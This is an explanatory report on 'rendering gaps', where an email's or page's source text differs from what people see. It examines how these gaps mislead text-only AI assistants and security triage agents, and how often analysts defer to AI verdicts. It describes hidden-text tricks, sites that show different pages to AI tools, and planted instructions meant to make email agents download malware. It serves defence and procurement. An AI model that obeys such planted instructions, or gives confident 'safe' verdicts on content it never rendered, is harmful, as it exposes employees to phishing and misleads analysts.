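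Prism still has to draw some layouts, which takes about 12 seconds per document. Li estimates that 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word files and almost all presentations contain the kinds of text that can require this.

LayerX's simplest recommendation requires no scanning. An assistant should avoid strong claims such as "The page is safe" if it can't render the page, analyse its fonts and compare the rendered view with the source text. This wouldn't detect any attack, but it would have prevented the false assurances in the BioShock test. The developer would have to build the limit into the product, because a model that receives only text may have no indication that a rendered version exists. An assistant could still warn about dangers in the source text, since a harmful command there is worth reporting whatever the page looks like.

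### OCR errors and harmless differences

If OCR misreads 3 words in every 100, a page whose source text matches its visible text still gets a score of about 3% in both directions. A program can allow for this by accepting words that differ by one letter, but it would then also accept "now" for "not". Dalmiere and colleagues note that poor image quality, busy backgrounds, unusual fonts and deliberate distortion make OCR less accurate. An attacker who distorts the visible text can therefore raise the score of a page that should look suspicious anyway, but can also make the text that OCR extracts useless to later filters.

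Developers also have to decide how faint text can be before it counts as invisible. *SnapGuard* (2026), which checks screenshots used by web agents for planted instructions, inverts the brightness of some areas to make faint text easier to read, because even faint text could influence an agent. PhantomLint estimates what a person would notice, so it blurs such text to make it harder to read. A team that reused SnapGuard's settings in a render-and-compare check could mistake hidden text for visible text.

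Many differences between the source text and the rendered view are harmless. Websites often include hidden labels for screen readers, such as "Skip to main content". Some use icon fonts, which display a stored character as a small picture, so OCR might read a magnifying glass as the letter Q. Other sites disguise real information. *WebFovea* (2026), which describes a system for operating websites from screenshots, reports ordinary sites that store digits as rarely used characters, which appear as numbers only in the site's own font. The system couldn't simply discard the affected passages. On one site, the disguised characters made up only 3.5% of a line, but they were the value it needed.

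A program can reduce false alarms by ignoring short labels and familiar icon fonts, as long as it checks the content of the hidden text. LayerX suggests raising the risk score when the source text looks harmless but the visible text contains commands to run. This would distinguish the BioShock page from a site that uses an unusual font for prices, though LayerX hasn't published a test of the scoring.

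### Cost, timing and the choice of viewer

PhantomLint averaged 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop, and 44 seconds on the set of real documents, many of them short CVs. At 44 seconds each, scanning a million messages a day would take about 500 such laptops running continuously. Many emails are shorter than a CV and a production system would be faster, but even at one second per message, the same volume would take about 12 machines.

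*SnapGuard*, by contrast, describes the overhead of lightweight OCR as negligible. Its OCR runs alongside a large model that is already processing the same screenshot, so it adds little to the total. A mail filter that currently reads only text would have to render each message as well as run OCR on it.

The picture also records only one moment. Khodayari and colleagues waited 30 seconds for each page's scripts to finish before testing whether an injection was visible. That is ample time for an ordinary page, but a page could change a minute later, or only after the visitor clicks something. An email can also change if its images come from the sender's server, because the sender can replace a harmless image after the filter has checked it.

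Different programs may also draw the same file differently. Li describes a Word document that says "the contract is valid" and has a floating text box containing the word "not". Depending on where a program places the box, the reader may see "the contract is not valid". When a file doesn't fix the layout, Prism draws it with two programs, LibreOffice and Apple Quick Look, and reports any disagreement instead of choosing a version. The two agreed on 25 of 26 test slides. Mail programs differ in the styling they support, so an email checked in one browser may look different to some recipients.

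### When the checker gets a different page

A website can also send different pages to different visitors, which makes even a perfect comparison misleading. Many AI tools include an identifying name, such as ChatGPT-User, when they request a page. A site could send a harmless page to that name and a scam to everyone else. If the checker renders the copy that the AI tool received, the picture matches the source text and both scores are zero.

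Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how often sites treat AI tools differently. In October 2026 they requested pages from popular websites under 15 names, including those of several AI companies, and compared the responses with those to otherwise identical requests under the Chrome browser's name. Across the 4,705 sites in the main results, requests under the name ChatGPT-User got the same page as Chrome on 74%, a refusal on 21%, and a different page on about 5%.

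Most of the page differences had little to do with AI. A bot with an invented name also got a different page on 2.9% of sites, often just a shorter version. Only four sites, none of them phishing sites, sent AI tools text that was addressed to AI systems and that browsers didn't receive. Three were documentation sites with notes for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, added a bank's sponsored content to the pages it sent to AI tools.

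This is good evidence that popular websites rarely send AI tools secret messages, but weak evidence about criminals, who have much more reason to do so and whose sites are seldom popular. Chen and colleagues also couldn't send requests from the AI companies' own network addresses, so a site that checks the address as well as the name could have hidden its special page from them. They then used Anthropic's real fetching tool to request 180 pages that had blocked their imitation of it. The real tool received 77% of them, so sites do treat real tools differently from imitations.

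Checkers encounter refusals more often than secret pages. Automated checkers often run a browser without a visible window. Even when such a browser identified itself as Chrome, 12.9% of the sites in a smaller sample refused it. A checker that receives an error page has nothing to compare, so it should report that it couldn't check the site instead of giving it a low score.

One remedy is to request the page twice, once as the AI tool and once as an ordinary browser, and compare the copies. The copies may differ only because advertisements, headlines and timestamps change between visits. When Chen and colleagues compared two Chrome requests, 7.2% of sites appeared to have changed, nearly as many as when one request used an AI tool's name. Their full method, which used three Chrome requests to estimate each page's normal variation, reduced the false alarms to 0.9% and still found 97% of the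 differences they had planted on test pages. It compares only text, so it would miss a scam that appears in an image.

A security tool built into the user's browser avoids the second request because it can take both the source text and the picture from the page the user has open. A mail filter can't do this for links in an email because it has to check them before the recipient opens them.

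## What security operations should change

A mail filter is often the first of several tools that check a suspicious email. In a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems and sorts its alerts, AI tools now also assess the emails that staff report, summarise them for analysts, and close some cases without human review. If these tools read only the source text, the same email can fool all of them.

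### One email's path through a security operations centre

Suppose an email displays a picture with instructions for staff to scan a QR code and confirm their payroll details. The email's source text contains a reference to the picture and a hidden paragraph about an office picnic.

The gateway filter checks the email before delivery. Filters commonly examine the sender, the links and the source text, and some, including Microsoft's, also read a picture of the message. A text-only filter finds only text about a picnic and no links. If it passes the email, the message reaches the inbox and the security team gets no alert.

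An employee sees the rendered email and may report it because the request looks odd. But if the employee first asks a text-only assistant, the assistant could say the email is harmless, as happened with LayerX's BioShock page, and the employee might then never report it.

A reported email may go to an AI triage agent, which decides whether it is a real threat. Some agents receive screenshots, while others apparently don't. A wrong "safe" verdict can end the investigation. According to the product page for Sublime Security's *Autonomous Security Analyst*, the agent also replies to the person who reported the email, so an employee who was rightly suspicious could be reassured and scan the QR code.

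If the case stays open, an analyst may start with an AI summary. A summary of the source text would describe a picnic notice. The analyst can still open a screenshot and see the payroll request, but the summary is meant to save the time that takes.

Once the analyst or the agent closes the case as harmless, nobody looks for other recipients, blocks the phishing site or resets passwords. A wrong "benign" verdict could also make the attacker's later emails more likely to be judged benign, because the agent considers how a sender's earlier messages were classified, according to Sublime Security's documentation, *ASA*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, describes a similar problem in systems with several AI agents, where one agent accepts another's false output as true.

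### What suppliers disclose about their triage agents

Microsoft says the inputs to its Phishing Triage Agent include the email's content, threat intelligence, the results of opening files and links in a safe environment, and screenshots of emails, web addresses and some file types. The screenshots let the agent examine the rendered view, so it should have a chance of reading the payroll request. The agent resolves the alert itself if it decides the report is a false alarm, but leaves the case open for an analyst if it finds a threat.

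Microsoft introduced the agent in March 2025, and later renamed it Security Alert Triage Agent and extended it to some cloud and identity alerts. Microsoft's page for the renamed agent no longer lists the input tools, and its marketplace listing gives the input only as "Alerts generated in Microsoft Defender". The agent probably still uses screenshots, since Microsoft says it is the same agent, but a buyer couldn't learn that from the newer pages.

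These pages don't give an accuracy figure either. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft study from before the general release, reports precision and recall of about 80% in the company's internal measurements, so about a fifth of the agent's malicious verdicts were wrong and it missed about a fifth of malicious emails. About 12% of the reported emails in the study's sample were malicious. At those rates, the agent would close about 880 of every 1,000 reports as harmless, including 24 phishing emails.

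The agent made no mistakes on the study's own 93 emails, but only 11 were malicious, too few for a reliable estimate. Bono expected the agent to improve after the study. There is no separate figure for emails that use a rendering gap.

The language model in Sublime Security's email agent receives only data that other software has extracted from the email. The agent can also open attachments, follow links and use computer vision, and *Introducing ASA, the Autonomous Security Analyst for email* mentions a screenshot service. But the agent chooses its tools for each message, so a buyer can't assume that it looks at a picture of every email. Customers decide whether it may clear benign messages without review. The company says the agent handles 99.7% of triage volume without an analyst, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy.

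Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* lists log searches, threat intelligence, and analysis of commands and running processes for Google's agent, but no tool that renders an email or takes a screenshot. The omission isn't surprising, since most of the alerts this agent handles have nothing to do with email, but the agent would probably miss the payroll picture. An example workflow in Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* closes an alert if the agent calls it a false positive with high confidence, and sends it to an analyst if the confidence is low or medium. The agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*.

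### An average that hides what a tool always misses

A supplier's published accuracy figure can hide a type of attack that the tool never catches. For example, if 10% of phishing emails use a rendering gap, a hypothetical tool that catches none of them but 95% of the rest would still catch 85.5% overall.

| Type of phishing email | Sent | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 855 | 45 |
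| Uses a rendering gap | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 855 (85.5%) | 145 |

The overall detection rate of 85.5% doesn't show that the misses are concentrated in one type of email. Rendering-gap emails are 10% of the phishing but 69% of what gets through, because the tool misses all 100 of them. A tool that caught 85.5% of each type would have the same overall rate but miss only 14 or 15 of those 100.

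The average is also a poor guide to progress. If the supplier raised the first tool's detection rate on ordinary phishing to 98%, the overall rate would rise to 88.2%, but the tool would still miss every rendering-gap email. If attackers instead began using the rendering gap in 30% of their emails, the original tool's overall rate would fall to 66.5%. A supplier whose test set contained no such emails would report 95% for that tool both before and after the change.

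The 10% is an assumption. Dalmiere and colleagues found that 47% of their reported phishing emails had the main text in an image, but many tools can read images, so a particular tool could miss a much smaller share.

CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI datasheet* gives a single accuracy figure, over 98%, for the company's triage tool. CrowdStrike says the tool assesses alerts from computers and other devices, so the rendering gap may hardly matter to it. But a buyer who sees a single figure like this for an email tool should ask for separate rates for hidden text, altered fonts and text in images. The product's own dashboard may not show weaknesses in these areas. For example, the performance page for Microsoft's renamed agent shows daily activity, average triage time and computing use, none of which would change if the agent missed a whole type of attack.

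### How far analysts defer to AI verdicts

Bono's study offers some of the best recent evidence on whether analysts catch an agent's mistakes. It had 167 professional analysts sort 25 emails each. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, a control group of 52 worked without AI, and the other 59 got the emails in the agent's order but didn't know that an agent was involved. Because the agent had made no mistakes on these emails, Bono added some by attaching false verdicts and plausible explanations to real emails.

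| Email and agent's verdict | Wrong answers, analysts who saw the verdict | Wrong answers, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent correct | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, agent correct | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, agent called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, agent called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

Each analyst's emails included a malicious one that the agent had supposedly called harmless. About 26 of the 56 analysts who saw that verdict missed the email, compared with about 9 of the 52 who didn't see it. The AI verdicts also helped analysts raise far fewer false alarms about harmless emails. On emails the agent called malicious, the differences from the control group were small enough to be chance, so analysts weren't simply accepting those verdicts.

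All the analysts could open a screenshot of each email, so preserving the rendered view won't necessarily prevent this kind of mistake. But the emails weren't designed to exploit a rendering gap. The analysts also knew that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which made some deference reasonable. The order of the emails may also explain part of the result, because analysts who saw the verdicts got the falsely cleared email after the flagged ones, while the control group got it in a random position. Results from the third group could have separated the effect of the verdicts from the effect of the order, but Bono doesn't report them for these emails.

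Bono seems to overstate the case in concluding that, because analysts usually agree with the agent, they gain little by reviewing emails it calls harmless. Analysts who saw the agent's false verdict still caught 54% of these phishing emails, while automatic closure would catch none. The study found "no statistically significant difference" in recall between analysts alone and analysts using an 80% accurate agent that closes cases. But recall was 79% for the first group and 70% for the second, so a modest loss of protection remains possible.

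Human review takes a lot of time. Analysts using the agent spent about 1.8 minutes on each harmless email. (The study's table gives this figure in seconds, but its totals only make sense in minutes.) At that speed, reviewing the 880 closed reports would take about 26 hours and find about 13 of the 24 missed phishing emails. That is about two hours of work for each phishing email found, but one stolen payroll login could cost a company far more than two hours of an analyst's pay.

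Other evidence is more limited. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) identifies over-reliance on language models as a central concern, but it draws on interviews with 25 security operations staff, which can't measure how often over-reliance happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies test how the presentation of an AI's confidence affects analysts' decisions.

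Some interface changes may reduce over-reliance on AI. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone.

### Official guidance

In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advised organisations using AI for cyber defence to check AI output against evidence before acting on it, require human approval for high-impact actions, and allow autonomous actions only if they are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. The joint version of this guidance from August, the New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), also lists the British and Canadian centres as co-authors.

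Closing an alert technically meets the last condition, because an analyst can reopen it. But nobody will reopen a case without a reason to think the verdict was wrong, and by then the attacker may have the employee's password. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is stricter and recommends AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also warns that attackers could put instructions in phishing emails to make email-monitoring agents download malware.

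The Australian guidance includes questions for suppliers about automation bias, uncertainty and protection from evasion. None covers whether a tool reads the source text or the rendered view, so buyers have to add that question. In the US, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* has a focus area on AI-enabled defence, but in August 2026 NIST still listed the profile as a draft, alongside *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026).

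### Asking suppliers and testing their answers

Buyers should ask whether the tool's model receives a picture of the email, text read from a picture, or only source text. Asking whether the tool uses computer vision is too vague, because a supplier could answer yes if the tool only looks for logos on linked pages. Buyers should also ask whether attachments and linked pages are handled differently, whether the tool renders every message or only some, and what it reports when rendering fails.

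Asking suppliers these questions takes very little effort, but their answers can go out of date. In Liu and Ming's tests, Gemini's web chat seemed to switch to text extraction for long PDFs without telling the user. A contract could require the supplier to announce such changes, though a small customer may lack the bargaining power to get that clause.

A harmless test may show whether a triage agent relies on an email's source text. Suppose two emails display the same picture of the sentence "The blue folder is on the shelf". Hidden text in the first email repeats the sentence, while hidden text in the second says that the folder is red. The agent should call both emails safe, so its verdict won't show what it read, but its explanation might. If it describes the second email as a note about a red folder, it relied on the source text.

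To measure detection, the team needs emails that the tool should flag as malicious, such as its own authorised phishing simulations with harmless links. Each email should have a plain version and a version in which the text the tool reads differs from what the recipient sees, so that the team can tell whether the mismatch caused a failure. A small test can expose a blind spot but can't rule one out, because a tool that catches all of 30 varied samples could still miss nearly 10% of such emails.

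Sublime Security recommends running its agent for a week or two in passive mode, where it writes reports but takes no action, and comparing its verdicts with what analysts would have done. This is a sensible trial for ordinary mail, but two weeks may bring few emails whose displayed content differs from their underlying text. Analysts should record their own verdicts before they read the agent's. A proper test might take a few days of staff time, and the team would have to repeat it after major updates.

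### Keeping the picture and recording failures to render

An analyst who has a picture of the email can check a summary in seconds. If the sender later replaces a remotely hosted image, the picture still shows what the email originally displayed. The team should also keep the source text, because the mismatch between it and the picture is evidence.

Where the screenshot appears probably matters. In Bono's trial, the verdict was on the main screen, while the screenshot was in a separate folder. It might be better to show the screenshot first and reveal the verdict after the analyst has decided, though the agent would then save less time.

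At half a megabyte each, 1,000 pictures a week would take up about 26 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. Privacy is a bigger concern because reported emails can contain salaries or medical details, so the team needs rules about who can open the pictures and when to delete them.

A tool that has not rendered an email should record "not rendered" instead of "safe". Stellar Cyber's *Alert Auto Triage* already has a similar verdict, "Inconclusive", and Sublime's agent always sends "unknown" messages to a person. "Not rendered" is more useful here because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence. A text-only tool could rate a picnic notice harmless with high confidence, and Google's example workflow would then close the alert.

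The extra work for analysts depends on how often rendering fails. If it failed for 5% of 1,000 weekly reports, they would have 50 more emails to review, which would take about 100 minutes at two minutes each. But a tool that never renders anything would give every email this label. The team would then have to concentrate on emails with images, attachments or a lot of hidden text. Attackers could also make rendering fail to create more work, but that would at least bring their emails to an analyst's attention.

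### A second signal before automatic closure

Two tools that read the same text tend to miss the same emails. Suppose a second tool in the invented example also catches 95% of ordinary phishing and no rendering-gap emails. If the tools' errors were independent, together they would miss about 2% of the phishing, but they would actually miss about 10% because all 100 rendering-gap emails would get past both. If the second tool instead examined the sender and caught 80% of each type, only 29 of the 1,000 emails would go undetected, even though that tool catches fewer emails on its own.

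Before an agent closes a case on its own, the team could require evidence that doesn't come from the source text, such as a render-and-compare check or a long history of genuine mail from the sender. However, an attacker who takes over a real account inherits that history. The employee's report is also useful evidence because the employee saw the rendered view. But about 88% of the reports in Bono's sample were harmless, so a report alone isn't enough reason to keep a case open.

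The second signal would reduce the time automation saves. Bono attributes 78% to 87% of the agent's productivity gain to letting analysts skip the emails it classifies as harmless. If the second signal cleared 70% of the 880 emails in the earlier example, analysts would still spend about 8 hours reviewing the other 264.

Reviewing a random 5% of the 880 closed cases would take less time, about 80 minutes, and would include one missed phishing email on average. That wouldn't protect many employees directly, but over a few months it would let the team estimate for itself how often the agent is wrong. The reviewers should work from the picture, without seeing the agent's verdict.

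### The case for relying on existing layers

A security team's existing defences may already catch most of these emails. Microsoft's other layers flagged more than 99% of the loan emails with split words, and *AI email security vs. traditional defenses* (Hassan, 2026) also recommends layered protection. Buying another filter may add little. In its own benchmarks, Microsoft (2026) found that other companies' products running on top of Defender were particularly useful for reducing promotional and bulk email, where the average improvement was about 17%.

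But the 99% figure covers all the emails in one campaign, while the emails that employees report have already got past the filter. In the invented example, rendering-gap emails rise from 10% of the phishing sent to 69% of the phishing delivered, so the triage agent gets a much harder mix than the gateway did. The same email can also weaken the other layers, for example by using a QR code instead of a link and coming from a trusted domain.

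The objection is strongest for a company whose filter and triage agent both render every message. Such a company would probably waste money building its own rendering system and could spend an afternoon on the blue-folder test instead. A company that lets a text-only agent close cases has much more to gain from changing its process, and the easiest immediate step is to turn off automatic closure for emails with images or attachments.
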